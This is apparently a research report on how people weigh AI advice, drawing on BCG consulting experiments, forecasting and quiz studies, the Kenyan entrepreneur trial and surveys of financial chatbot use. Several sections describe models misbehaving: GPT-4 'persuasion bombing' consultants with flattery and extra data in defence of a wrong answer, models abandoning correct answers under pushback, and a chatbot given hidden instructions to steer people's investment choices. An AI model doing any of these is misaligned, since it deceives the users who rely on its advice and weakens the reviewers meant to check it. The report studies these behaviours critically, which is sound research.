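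On the shoe tasks, GPT-4 helped the consultants work faster and give better answers. Business students graded the answers but didn't have to know anything about shoes, so Dell'Acqua and colleagues had people with experience in footwear design grade them again. They saw an even larger improvement, of 36% to 39%. The gain was smaller, 12% to 14%, when designers rated only the creativity of individual shoe ideas. Consultants who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier task without AI gained the most, but the top half gained too.

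These grades measure how good the proposals looked to people who knew the field, not whether the shoes would have sold. Clients usually judge a proposal the same way when they pay for it.

### A case chosen to mislead the model

The clothing case came with a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed how a careful reader would interpret it. GPT-4 tended to miss this and reach the wrong conclusion even when it had all the material. The researchers deliberately sought a task that consultants would do well and GPT-4 would do badly, and they tested and revised the case several times to achieve this.

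Consultants in the two GPT-4 groups were, on average, 19 percentage points less likely to pick the right brand than those without AI. Of the 244 consultants with GPT-4, 85 got it wrong. If they had made mistakes at the same rate as those without AI, about 38 would have been wrong. So roughly one in five consultants with GPT-4 gave a wrong answer because of it, on the kind of problem their firm uses to screen job applicants.

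Graders who didn't know which brand was correct scored the arguments of GPT-4 users higher than those of non-users, even among consultants who had chosen the wrong brand. A partner who reads only the final memos could easily prefer a memo that recommends the wrong brand.

The researchers picked the case for its difficulty, so the 19-point drop doesn't measure how often GPT-4 would mislead a consultant in a normal month. Suppose AI raises accuracy by 10 points on ordinary cases and lowers it by 19 points on misleading ones. The consultant would still be more accurate on average with AI unless more than about a third of the cases were misleading (10 ÷ 29 ≈ 0.34). Nobody knows the real share, and it would be lower if the consultant could recognise some misleading cases in advance and do them without AI.

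The tasks that AI does badly are hard to recognise. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe the limits of AI as a "jagged frontier", meaning that a model can do one task well and fail at another that looks no harder to a person. They also cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and others in which AI helped people more with creating content than with making decisions. This is a useful rule of thumb, but a single project usually includes both. A consultant who has seen GPT-4 write an excellent press release has little reason to expect it to make mistakes with a spreadsheet.

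### Training that may have backfired

The prompting overview improved the shoe proposals a little. On the clothing case, consultants who had received the overview were less accurate than those with GPT-4 alone (60.0% against 70.6%) and finished nearly five minutes sooner. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, since a gap at least that large would appear about 8% of the time if the overview had no effect.

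The overview covered ways to use GPT-4 effectively, which may have led people to hand over more of the work. In Skitka's flight simulator, the training that reduced wrong actions had explained the errors that automation causes and how to avoid them. A firm that teaches its staff to write better prompts shouldn't assume they have also learned to check the answers.

### Later models

GPT-4 was the most capable model available in mid-2023, but it is now several generations old. Later models are much better at combining a spreadsheet with interview notes, so many of them would probably solve this case. The version of the study published in March 2026 still tests only GPT-4. Dell'Acqua and colleagues accept that new models may succeed at tasks that earlier ones failed, so the 70.6% and 60.0% figures apply only to one model and one case.

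Newer models have improved unevenly on other business tasks. In Allen and McDonald's simulated battery company, some newer models did worse than both earlier ones and the average MBA student. So consultants probably still solve some cases better without AI, but those cases won't be the ones GPT-4 got wrong.

A more accurate model could make its users' decisions better or worse. It will mislead them less often, but they will also have less practice at catching its mistakes and may check less. Suppose, as an invented example, that GPT-4 fails on one case in five and people catch half the failures, so 10% of the final answers are wrong. If a newer model fails on one case in 20 and people catch only a tenth of the failures, 4.5% are wrong. The newer model is clearly the better choice in this example, even though its users are much worse at catching its mistakes.

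### What happened when consultants pushed back

BCG's platform for the experiment recorded every prompt and reply. Steven Randazzo and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the main study, used these logs to see what happened when consultants questioned GPT-4's answer to the clothing case. Walsh summarises their findings for MIT Sloan in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*.

When consultants asked for clarification or pointed out a problem, GPT-4 often produced more arguments for the same recommendation. It first added statistics. If the consultant persisted, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort. Further questioning led to a wider mix of tactics. Randazzo and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested data and analysis could overwhelm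 users and lead them to override their own judgement.

The researchers sorted the replies into three kinds of appeal from Aristotle's account of rhetoric. The last column gives an invented example of each, as a reply to the finance director from earlier in this report asking whether the £4.2 million forecast accounted for the recent loss of a major customer.

| Appeal | What GPT-4 did in the logs | Imagined reply to the director |
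|---|---|---|
| Credibility (*ethos*) | Apologised for errors but called them minor, displayed its calculations, or said the user hadn't supplied the data | "Sorry for the rounding error. The full calculation still gives £4.2 million." |
| Logic (*logos*) | Added figures and comparisons that supported its first answer | "Sales rose in six of the last eight quarters." |
| Emotion (*pathos*) | Agreed with the user, echoed their words and spoke of "we" | "You're right to raise this. We can be confident about next quarter." |

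None of the replies in the last column mentions the missing customer, although they all sound responsive and the first two may be true.

Walsh puts the number of consultants in the study at 72, while Stackpole (2026), writing for *Harvard Business Review*, puts it at 244. Both are probably right. In the main experiment, 119 consultants worked on the clothing case with GPT-4 alone and 125 with GPT-4 and the overview, 244 in total. The 72 were probably those who tried to check GPT-4's answer during the conversation.

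The number of prompts fits this reading. Walsh reports 4,339 prompts, which is about 18 each for 244 people. For 72 people it would be about 60 each, or more than two a minute, since consultants with GPT-4 spent an average of 28 minutes on the case. If this reading is correct, only about 30% of the consultants with GPT-4 challenged it at all. Some of the others may have checked its answer against the spreadsheet and interviews without telling the model.

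### Objections to the persuasion study

Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning and technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the case has a correct answer. He also argues that a model that defends its answer when asked to validate it is behaving as people do, since a business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor.

Doubt about the correct answer is reasonable for a strategy question. The company is fictional, so no sales figures can settle which brand it should have backed, and the people who graded the answers were themselves BCG consultants. But 84.5% of the consultants without AI chose the same brand, compared with the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three, so the material evidently led most careful readers to the same answer. Their shared profession could have led them all to the same mistake, but in this one case that seems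 less likely than GPT-4 having misread the notes.

A bigger problem is that the study has no comparison group for the persuasion. Everyone who challenged GPT-4 got whatever reply it produced, so the logs don't show whether a consultant who chose the wrong brand was talked into it or would have chosen it anyway. Researchers could test this by randomly replacing some of the replies with a plain list of the evidence for and against each brand, then checking whether more people got the case right.

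The behaviour is harmful because GPT-4 kept defending a wrong answer. The three categories don't capture this either, since a model that was right would also cite figures and show its calculations when questioned, and those replies would count as appeals to logic and credibility.

The logs suggest that asking a model to justify itself is a poor way to find out whether it is right. Walsh quotes Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, as saying that the whole human-in-the-loop architecture, in which a person reviews or approves an AI output before it takes effect, is "compromised". That goes too far, because about 65% of the consultants with GPT-4 still chose the right brand, and a reviewer can check an answer without debating it with the model. Walsh's practical advice fits the evidence better, and includes checking facts outside the chat and asking the model for neutral answers instead of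 confident ones.

### Models that give way

Other tests have found nearly the opposite problem, the sycophancy that led some models to accept flawed business targets. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models changed their answer 56.1% of the time on average when a user disputed it with a full argument. They changed it 84.5% of the time after the most effective casual challenge, which included no such argument.

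Among the more formal challenges, those with more reasoning were more persuasive. GPT-4o mini changed its answer 37.6% of the time after a full argument, 17.4% after a shortened one and 4.2% when the user gave only a different answer. For some models, it also seems to matter whether the argument comes up in a conversation. GPT-4.1 gave way to 36.2% of full arguments from a user, but to only 26.5% when it acted as a judge. GPT-4o mini gave way more often as a judge (46.1%) than in conversation (37.6%).

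These percentages aren't error rates, because changing an answer is sometimes the right thing to do. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) uses only medical cases that the model first got right, so any change of answer is a mistake. The researchers then tell the model that it is wrong, either without offering an alternative or by naming a specific incorrect answer. They also test whether plausible clinical arguments, written by GPT-4o for each wrong option, can change its answer.

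Models can be both too stubborn and too compliant, perhaps partly because of how users word their challenges. The BCG consultants often asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its recommendation, which invites more argument, whereas users in the other tests told the model that it was wrong, which invites agreement. The tests also differ in model, task and year. A single reply can combine both behaviours, as when GPT-4 told consultants they were correct but kept its original conclusion.

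Challenging a model's answer is useless as a check if the model always defends its answer or always abandons it. A good adviser would hold firm when right and back down when wrong, so the user could learn something from the reaction. A model with either habit reacts the same way whether or not the £4.2 million forecast is sound, so the finance director would learn more by checking the order book.

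### Small businesses in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya, whose decisions affected their own businesses. By contrast, the Nvidia executives had no money at stake in their forecasts, and the BCG consultants were advising a fictional company. The researchers randomly gave some of the entrepreneurs an AI business assistant powered by GPT-4. The assistant worked through WhatsApp, according to ICTworks (2024), and the other entrepreneurs received a standard business guide. During the five-month experiment, the researchers measured the effect on revenues and profits.

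Otis and colleagues found that the AI assistant had no clear effect on entrepreneurs' performance on average. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that entrepreneurs who were performing poorly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who were performing well may have done over 15% better. An earlier version reported a similar pattern, with a loss of about 8% and a gain of just over 15%.

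If the two groups were equal in size, a 10% loss and a 15% gain would average to a 2.5% gain. Small-business income varies so much from month to month that a study of this size could easily miss an effect that small. An assistant can therefore help some users and harm others without showing a clear effect on average, and a firm that measured only the average could miss both the harm and the benefit.

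Luck alone can't easily explain the split between weak and strong businesses. The researchers compared entrepreneurs who had the assistant with entrepreneurs who had the business guide and whose businesses had been doing about as well. Weak businesses often recover and strong ones often slip back whatever advice they get, but this would have happened in both groups. The exact sizes of the effects are less certain, because each estimate rests on only part of the sample. They are also effects relative to the guide, which may differ from the assistant's effect on someone with no advice.

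### Choosing which advice to follow

Otis and colleagues found no sign that the stronger entrepreneurs asked better questions or got better answers. The difference seemed to come from which suggestions people acted on, and perhaps how well they carried them out.

The same advice could help one owner and hurt another. Suppose the assistant gives two café owners the same five suggestions, and each owner has time for two.

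| Suggestion | Effect on profit |
|---|---|
| Open an hour earlier for commuters | +9% |
| Buy flour jointly with a neighbour | +6% |
| Repaint the sign | 0% |
| Offer free delivery | −4% |
| Cut all prices by a fifth | −6% |

An owner who picks the first two gains 15%, and one who picks the last two loses 10%. I chose these numbers to match the Kenyan results, but they are plausible. Every suggestion sounds sensible, and someone who picked two at random would gain 2% on average. The right choice depends on information the assistant may not have, such as whether any commuters pass the café before seven, or whether the owner's margins are large enough to allow a price cut.

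This may be why weaker businesses lost out. Judging which of several plausible ideas will work is a large part of running a business, so people who are bad at it will tend to have struggling businesses and to pick the wrong suggestions. This explanation is a guess, because Otis and colleagues assigned the assistant at random but let people choose what to do with its advice. Struggling owners may instead have recognised the best ideas but lacked the cash or staff to try them.

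This is the reverse of what happened with the shoe proposals at BCG, where the weaker consultants gained the most. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite similar results from customer support, where AI mainly helped less skilled workers, and from law exams, where it helped the weakest students a great deal and made the strongest ones worse. In those settings, the task was mostly to write text, so a consultant could get credit for submitting a good paragraph from GPT-4. A café owner who gets a good paragraph about pricing still has to decide whether to change the prices.

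Better models could narrow the gap by making fewer harmful suggestions. If the assistant had not suggested free delivery or the price cut, even the owner who chose worst would have gained 6%. The assistant could also ask about commuters and margins before suggesting anything, so that the model would make some of the choices now left to the owner. That would help owners who choose badly, if the model chose better than they did.

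## Experiments on how people weigh AI advice about money and forecasts

The Kenyan entrepreneurs had five months of suggestions to choose from, so nobody can tell how much weight they gave any one suggestion. Researchers can measure this in simpler experiments that record a person's judgement before and after the advice, and often how sure the person is each time. The researchers randomly vary the advice's source, quality or presentation, and usually pay people according to their final judgement. Ideally, one group gets no advice, which shows how often people change their minds just because they have a second chance.

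Most participants in these experiments are online volunteers who earn a few dollars for 10 to 15 minutes' work. They are an imperfect stand-in for a finance director, who knows the business, can check the order book and must explain the forecast to colleagues. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. Someone with a job at stake might check the advice more carefully, or might follow it because they could blame the chatbot if it were wrong. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what influences people's decisions than of how large the effect would be for a manager.

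### More accurate and more overconfident

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) first asked 545 people yes-or-no questions without giving them any advice. The questions combined facts from Wikidata, an online database, so that answering took some reasoning. People were right 66% of the time and 70% confident on average.

Participants could earn a bonus under a rule that rewards honest statements of confidence. A computer draws a number between 0 and 100. If the number is below the participant's stated confidence, they win the bonus if their answer is right. If the number is equal or higher, they enter a lottery for the bonus, with that number as their percentage chance of winning. Someone who is 70% sure but claims 90% is worse off when the draw is 80, because they rely on an answer with a 70% chance of being right instead of a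 lottery with an 80% chance.

In a second experiment, 1,161 people answered similar questions and could then revise their answers. One group saw nothing new, another saw a model's answer, and a third saw the answer along with the model's stated confidence.

| What people saw | Accuracy, before and after | Confidence, before and after | Overconfidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8%, 65.2% | 68.1%, 69.2% | 3.3, 4.0 points |
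| Model's answer | 63.0%, 69.0% | 66.7%, 77.7% | 3.7, 8.7 points |
| Answer and model's confidence | 62.4%, 69.9% | 68.5%, 84.5% | 6.1, 14.6 points |

Compared with the first group, seeing the model's answer raised accuracy by 5.6 points, and seeing its confidence as well raised accuracy by 7.0. The difference between these gains could be due to chance. But seeing the model's confidence clearly made people more overconfident. Their overconfidence rose by 7.6 points, compared with 4.2 when they saw only the answer.

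Participants made good use of the models' answers. The three models were right about 70% of the time on average, so someone who copied every answer would have done hardly better than the participants did. But the models' stated confidence averaged about 92%, and participants who saw it ended up with confidence that was lower than the models' but still far too high.

The models' confidence was informative, but people could not tell from the stated figures how accurate the advice was. When a model was more than 90% confident, it was right almost 80% of the time. When it stated a lower figure, usually between 80% and 90%, it was right about half the time, no better than chance. This lower-confidence advice did not improve accuracy and raised overconfidence by 13 to 16 points. A corrected figure, such as "answers like this are right half the time", might have helped, but Sun and colleagues didn't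 test one.

The experiment used GPT-4o, o1 and a small version of Llama 3.1, all from 2024, and its questions weren't about finance. Newer models are more accurate and some are much better calibrated, so the same experiment would probably produce less overconfidence today.

One problem with the experiment's design is that people's first judgements may not be quite what they would have thought on their own. People who saw both the answers and the confidence figures were no faster at making these judgements in the first round, but they got faster over the ten rounds, possibly because they put in less effort once they knew that help was coming.

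### How better accuracy can lose money

Sun and colleagues argue that advice can make people worse off, even though it makes them more accurate, because overconfident people commit too much money.

Suppose a project returns £100 if the manager's judgement is right and nothing if it is wrong. A manager who feels 67% sure will pay up to £67 for it. The table applies the rounded averages for people who saw only the model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 69%, while their confidence rose from 67% to 78%.

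| Cost of project | Before advice | After advice | Effect of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| £60 | Invests, gains £3 on average | Invests, gains £9 | £6 better |
| £65 | Invests, loses £2 | Invests, gains £4 | £6 better |
| £75 | Declines | Invests, loses £6 | £6 worse |
| £85 | Declines | Declines | None |

The advice causes losses on projects that cost between £69 and £78, because it makes them look profitable when they aren't. Whether the advice helps overall depends on how many of these projects the manager comes across.

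In the general version, the person chooses an amount of investment, *e*, which costs *c*(*e*) and earns π × *e* if the judgement is right. If *p* is the true chance of being right, then

expected welfare = *p* × π × *e* − *c*(*e*)

But the person chooses *e* as if the chance were *p* + *b*, where *b* is their overconfidence, and so invests too much. If accuracy rises slightly and overconfidence stays the same, welfare changes at the rate

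π × *e* − *b* × π × *e*′

where *e*′ is how strongly investment responds to the perceived chance of success. The first term is the gain from being right more often on money already committed. The second is the loss from drawing an overconfident person into investing even more. If the investment is small but very responsive, the loss can be larger, so greater accuracy alone can reduce welfare.

Greater accuracy can do harm, but this is probably uncommon. With the cost function that Sun and colleagues use as their example, greater accuracy does harm on its own only if the project's true odds of success are too low to justify any investment. Harm is more likely if overconfidence rises at the same time. The participants never chose how much to invest, so the experiment shows overconfidence, but the resulting loss is a prediction from theory.

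### Forecasts with two AI advisers

Liu and Sinchaisri's municipal forecasting experiment, the City Manager game, is closer to office work. The 69 participants, all on a university course, forecast figures such as the number of applications to a city grant programme. The forecast they made after seeing advice counted for 75% of their score.

The average error fell by 34% to 41% in each of the game's three parts. Nobody forecast twice without advice, but people who answered yes-or-no questions twice without advice had done barely better the second time, so most of this improvement probably came from the advice.

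In some rounds, participants saw recommendations from both an enterprise AI and a personal one. In their final forecasts, they gave an average weight of 0.37 to the enterprise AI's recommendation, 0.28 to the personal AI's and 0.35 to their own first estimate.

In ten other rounds, participants could see the personal AI's recommendation only if they typed a code within eight or ten seconds. About 51% obtained it when the code had four characters, and 25% when it had ten. Much of the drop came from failed attempts, since the share who tried fell only from 54% to 42%. Twenty people never obtained the advice, and three obtained it every time. Because the codes got longer in a fixed order, boredom or harder questions may also have contributed to the drop.

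A typing test is an artificial obstacle to getting advice, but people outside experiments also have to decide whether to ask for it. Someone who gives a chatbot's forecasts a weight of 0.6 but consults it for only one forecast in four isn't deferring to it very much overall. Experiments that show the advice to everyone don't measure how often people would seek it.

Liu and Sinchaisri also tested whether an enterprise system could cancel out the personal assistant's errors by being wrong in the opposite direction. If the true figure is 500 and the personal AI recommends 560, the enterprise system recommends 440, so that the two average 500. The first estimate gets in the way, however. Someone who began at 600 and used the weights above would settle on

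(0.35 × 600) + (0.37 × 440) + (0.28 × 560) ≈ 530

That is better than the 552 they would reach if the enterprise system simply recommended 500. In the game, the average error was 24.9 with this method and 30.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A real firm couldn't copy the method, because the researchers used the true answer to construct the advice. The firm would also have to show employees a number it believed to be wrong.

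### Errors from an organisation's own adviser

The game provides little evidence that people are less wary of a chatbot that belongs to their bank or employer, since advice with the enterprise label ranked first on one measure of how much weight people gave it and last on another. Blanchard and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in a review of 18 studies and found that experiments on advisers backed by real organisations are rare.

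Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than financial decisions and forecasting. In one experiment on choosing a car, people used either ordinary search or an LLM-based tool that sometimes gave wrong product information. They were more satisfied with the LLM tool even when their decisions were less accurate. In another experiment, members of the public who used a model to identify a medical condition did no better than people using their ordinary resources, although the models scored higher when working alone. A bank that judges its chatbot by customer satisfaction, or tests it without customers, could therefore miss errors that customers act on.

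None of the studies compared different kinds of content within one experiment, so we don't know whether customers would check a chatbot's figure for an early-repayment charge more carefully than the opening hours it gives for a branch. Even when the correct figure is easy to find, it may not help the customer. Blanchard and colleagues cite a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

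### An assistant that disagrees with the experts

Following AI advice is most clearly a mistake when the person has good evidence against it. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck studied this in *Trust and reliance on AI* (2024), an experiment on the extent and consequences of overreliance. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), the experiment showed that people may follow AI advice over experts and clear evidence, even when this harms themselves and others. People who trusted the system more in that situation were more likely to rely on it.

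Yazan and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 407 UK adults. Participants read about a fictional city that planned to build an automatic flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Each participant approved or rejected this budget, talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.4, and decided again. The assistant used the same prepared points with everyone to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

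The assistant's tone was either neutral or warm, with greetings, praise and emojis, and its explanations were either general or related to the participant's job or hobbies. Under every style, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget now rejected it. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it.

The assistant's style did affect how much confidence people kept in the experts, and the plain, neutral assistant reduced it most. Assistants that were only warm, or only made personal references, reduced confidence by about 7 points less on a 100-point scale, but an assistant that did both reduced it about as much as the plain one. Friendliness therefore doesn't explain why so many people deferred.

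Yazan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, but their design doesn't establish this. The experts never replied to the assistant, and each of the assistant's answers ended by encouraging the participant to reconsider the budget. No participants heard the same arguments from a person or read them on a page, so a human consultant might have changed just as many minds. The case also had no correct answer and the participants had nothing at stake, so the switches show that the assistant influenced people, but not that anyone decided badly.

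### An investment choice

Researchers at Google DeepMind compared a chatbot with written arguments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They asked 3,309 people in the UK, the US and India to divide a hypothetical sum, such as £1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. About a third then read cards with analysts' one-sided views. The others had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to promote one of the funds.

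There were two versions of the chatbot. The researchers told one not to deceive people or invent facts, and told the other to use manipulative tactics. These percentages come from the counts they report:

| What people did afterwards | Read cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved most of the money to the promoted fund, having first preferred the other | 35% | 62% | 65% |
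| Moved at least half of the remaining money into the promoted fund, having not preferred the other | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Staked some of a real bonus on their chosen portfolio | 52% | 60% | 62% |

A hidden goal alone made a large difference to how many people switched funds or staked their bonus, and adding an instruction to manipulate made no clear difference. A chatbot whose owner earns more from some products than from others may therefore be able to steer the people it advises without any tricks.

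Part of the effect may have come from the conversation itself, since people could ask questions and may have learned more about the funds than the cards could teach them. Conversation made the most difference in finance, and it didn't always persuade more people than cards did. On a public policy, 46% switched sides with the chatbot that was told not to deceive, compared with 31% with cards. On health supplements, the cards did better, with 46% switching compared with 41% for that chatbot.

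It's hard to say how many of these people chose badly. Neither fund was right for everyone, and the model promoted its assigned fund whatever the person's circumstances, so the changes had little to do with suitability. Staking the bonus wasn't clearly a mistake either. The stake would supposedly double if the portfolio grew by more than 5%, halve if it fell by more than 5%, and otherwise stay the same. If growth and decline were equally likely, anyone willing to take a small risk should have accepted. The bonus was also only £1 in the UK and $1 in the US, so people may guard their actual savings more carefully.

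### The same advice in an expert's voice

Kapadia and colleagues tested whether people judge financial advice by its source or by the way it is written. They had GPT-5.3 Instant write advice in a neutral, analytical voice on eight personal decisions, such as how to deal with credit-card debt or how much to keep for emergencies. They then rewrote each reply by hand in the style of a certified financial planner and of a member of an online community, keeping the facts, the recommendation and the main reasons the same. Some participants saw the correct source label, some a false one and some none.

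When 285 US adults compared the three versions side by side, 47.4% ranked the expert style first, 29.1% the online community style and 23.5% the AI style. The order was the same among people who saw no labels. Labelling advice as coming from an AI had no detectable effect on how people rated its clarity, its safety or the knowledge behind it, but an expert label made the source seem more knowledgeable.

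Only 7% of participants said the source had influenced their ranking, while 66% mentioned clear reasoning. But the main reasoning was the same in all three versions, so what participants called better reasoning was probably largely better presentation. Presentation can't be the whole explanation, because independent readers found potentially important extra information in five of the eight sets, mostly in the online-community versions.

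So people didn't hold the AI label against the advice, but they did like the AI's writing less. A user or a company can change the writing style with one line in a prompt. A chatbot that writes like a financial planner would probably seem more trustworthy while giving the same advice. How much more people would act on it is unknown, because the researchers asked participants whether they would feel comfortable following the advice but didn't observe any decisions.

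This preference for the expert style is consistent with the flood-barrier experiment, where people sided with an AI against experts. The two sources in that experiment disagreed and only the AI could answer questions, whereas the sources in this one agreed on everything and differed only in tone. Nobody has yet tested whose advice people follow when a chatbot and a financial planner disagree and both can answer questions.

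### Who relies too much

The flood budget and two-fund experiments had the largest swings, but they had no right answer, so their results don't show who relied too much on the AI. The yes-or-no quiz and the City Manager game did have right answers, and in both, people became more accurate on average after seeing AI advice. The quiz results also show which people the advice affected most.

Among people with below-median confidence in their first answer, seeing the model's answer raised accuracy by 8.6 points, or 11.9 if they also saw the model's confidence. Their overconfidence rose by 7.0 and 14.1 points, respectively. More confident people barely changed on either measure. It makes sense to rely more on advice when unsure, and the less confident participants became more accurate by doing so, but their confidence rose more than their accuracy.

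When the model was also less sure, however, advice lowered accuracy by about 3 points and raised overconfidence by 19 to 23 points. Sun and colleagues found that people and models were usually unsure about different questions (the correlation between their confidence levels was only 0.08), so these cases did not dominate the results. Shared uncertainty may be more common in business forecasts. If next quarter's sales are hard to predict because a large customer is undecided, neither the finance director nor the chatbot will know what to expect, and the advice could do the most harm when the director most wants it.

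Knowing about AI doesn't reliably protect people from relying on it too much. In the flood-barrier experiment, people who rated their own AI literacy higher were more likely to follow the assistant, even though they rated its competence lower. In Kapadia and colleagues' study, by contrast, people who considered themselves AI-literate rated the advice as clearer and its source as more knowledgeable. Yazan and colleagues also cite research that measured AI literacy with a test, in which people with lower scores were more receptive to AI. Self-ratings may partly measure confidence, which could explain the conflicting results. Asking employees whether they feel comfortable with AI is therefore not enough to identify those who need help.

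The evidence on financial literacy is more limited. Kapadia and colleagues measured it with three standard questions about interest, inflation and diversification. The average score was 2.66 out of 3, so they had few low scorers to compare. People with higher scores rated the source of the advice as slightly more knowledgeable, and their willingness to follow it depended more closely on whether they trusted it. Participants were never asked to tell good advice from bad, so these results don't show that higher scorers were better at spotting bad advice.

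## Evidence from actual use: surveys, market data and reported losses

Outside the laboratory, people choose whether to ask a chatbot, and nobody records what they would have done without it. But they are risking their savings or their firm's reputation, rather than the bonus of a pound or two offered in experiments. The evidence comes from surveys, hedge funds' trades and a few errors that became public.

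### How many people ask AI about money

The best-known British figure comes from a 2025 survey by Lloyds Banking Group. TechRepublic's *Brits Bank on AI* reports that 56% of the UK adults surveyed had used AI in the past year for budgeting, saving or information about money. Lloyds has an interest in the subject, since it was launching its own AI financial assistant in November 2025 (Jones, 2025, *Lloyds Banking Group launches AI-powered financial assistant*).

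US estimates range from about one adult in seven to more than half. Three of the estimates in the table come from the research company J.D. Power. They appear in *How Consumers Are Leveraging AI in Financial Services* (2025), *U.S. Consumers Increasingly Turn to Non-Bank Sources for Financial Advice*, and WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*, which has the newest of the three. The others come from TD Bank, via Customer Experience Dive; the personal finance website NerdWallet, in El Issa's *Data*; and the pollster Gallup, in Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*.

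| Sponsor and its business | Date | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD Bank (bank) | 2026 | Using AI to help with decisions about managing money | 55% |
| J.D. Power (sells consumer research) | July 2025 | Using AI for financial advice or information in the past three months | 51% |
| J.D. Power | Reported August 2026 | Turning to AI for help managing finances in the past three months | 40% |
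| NerdWallet (financial companies pay it to feature their products) | June 2026 | Ever asking a chatbot a personal finance question | 26% |
| J.D. Power | September 2025 | Typically seeking financial advice from AI | 14% |
| Edward Jones (sells advice from human advisers), with Gallup | Spring 2026 | Using AI for financial guidance in the past year | about 14% |

Each survey had at least 2,000 respondents, so chance explains little of the spread. Most of it probably comes from how the questions were worded and, in one case, from who answered.

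J.D. Power reports that 51% of consumers have used AI for financial advice, but that figure is probably a share of people who already use AI. In the same survey, 72% said they used AI for banking or financial services at least occasionally, although only 51% said they used AI to find information at all. Both can be true only if the later questions went just to AI users. In that case, about 26% of consumers had used AI for financial advice (51% of 51%). Choukhmane and colleagues cite J.D. Power and Lloyds as evidence that around half of adults in the US and UK use AI for financial guidance, but the US share seems closer to a quarter.

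TD Bank's 55% should also be treated with caution, because its figure for the previous year was 10% and no other survey shows a similar jump. Customer Experience Dive describes the earlier figure as measuring use of AI to manage personal finances and the later one as measuring its use to aid decisions, so the question may have changed.

The Gallup survey has the best sample. Its 5,075 respondents came from a panel designed to represent the US population (Morga, 2026, *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*). Kapadia and colleagues cite the survey's 18% figure, which covers only people who had sought guidance. That group makes up about three-quarters of adults, so the share of all adults is the 14% in the table. That may be too low, because far more people said they had done their own research on the internet, and some of them probably read an AI-written answer at the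 top of the search results without counting it as AI use.

### Asking, acting and deferring

People can use AI for financial guidance without deferring to it, for example by asking a chatbot what an index fund is. NerdWallet's survey comes closest to separating use from deference, because respondents reported what they did next. The table converts the survey's percentages into numbers of people.

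| Out of 1,000 US adults | Number |
|---|---|
| Had asked a chatbot about personal finance | 260 |
| Had ever acted on its advice | about 70 |
| Most recently acted at once | about 14 |
| Most recently asked the chatbot follow-up questions first | about 25 |
| Most recently did more research or talked to a person first | about 30 |

The answers about the most recent occasion add up to 99%, so each person seems to have given only one. If so, 56% of those who acted had consulted only the chatbot, although some may have done several things and picked the first on the list. Asking the chatbot follow-up questions is a weak check, as some of BCG's consultants found when they challenged GPT-4.

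Only about 134 people in the sample had acted on advice, so these last figures could be off by about eight percentage points. Results also vary widely between surveys. In J.D. Power's *Financially Stressed Canadians Expect Banks to Provide Guidance but Turn to AI* (2026), 73% of Canadians who had used AI for financial advice had acted on it, compared with 27% of NerdWallet's users. Acting on advice can involve small decisions as well as large ones such as retirement planning. WNYC describes people who asked how to stretch their budgets and got suggestions such as buying store-brand cereal. J.D. Power also found that Canadians acted on their bank's advice about as often, so the 73% may reflect how people treat advice in general more than how they treat AI.

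Acting on advice doesn't prove deference either. David Kendrick, an IT manager in Ohio, told WNYC that he asked ChatGPT whether to use a pay rise to reduce his debts or to put more into his retirement account. ChatGPT suggested the retirement account, and he did that. He may have been leaning that way already, since he also said he likes the reassurance that his plans look sound.

People's opinions of AI are a poor guide to how they use it. In Gallup's survey, only 3% of US adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's expertise with money. American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* reports that 18% of TD Bank's respondents would trust AI to make financial recommendations autonomously, about a third of the share who use it for decisions. *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports on a survey of 666 people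 aged 18 to 40 who owned or were considering investments. Of these, 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI, while 86% understood the need to check the sources it cites. At least 24% must have held both views, and a survey can't show which one they follow when they have money to invest.

### What a reported loss leaves out

FA Magazine's *AI Chatbots Aren't Immune To Giving Bad Money Advice, Studies Find* (2025) reports that 19% of 2,000 Americans in a 2025 survey said they had lost more than $100 because of bad AI advice. The survey was conducted for Pearl, a company that provides AI answers checked by human experts. PBS News' *When managing your money* still cited the figure in July 2026.

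The 19% figure is hard to reconcile with Pearl's other results. Ohio Society of CPAs' *Poll* (2025) reports that 20% of respondents had acted on AI financial advice. If both numbers are shares of all respondents, about 95% of those who acted on the advice lost money, which is not believable. The headline of Kessel (2025), *Nearly 1 in 5 People Who Took Financial Advice from AI Lost*, makes the 19% a share of those who took advice, or about 4% of Americans, but the text below it says 19% of Americans. The questions may have covered different periods, since 22% said they had followed AI advice on buying stocks, more than the 20% who had reportedly acted on any AI financial advice.

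NerdWallet's survey, taken nine months later, suggests a much smaller number. About 7% of adults had acted on a chatbot's advice, and 29% of those, or about 2% of adults, said the most recent occasion had hurt their finances. The share who had ever lost money this way must be higher, but it can't exceed 7%.

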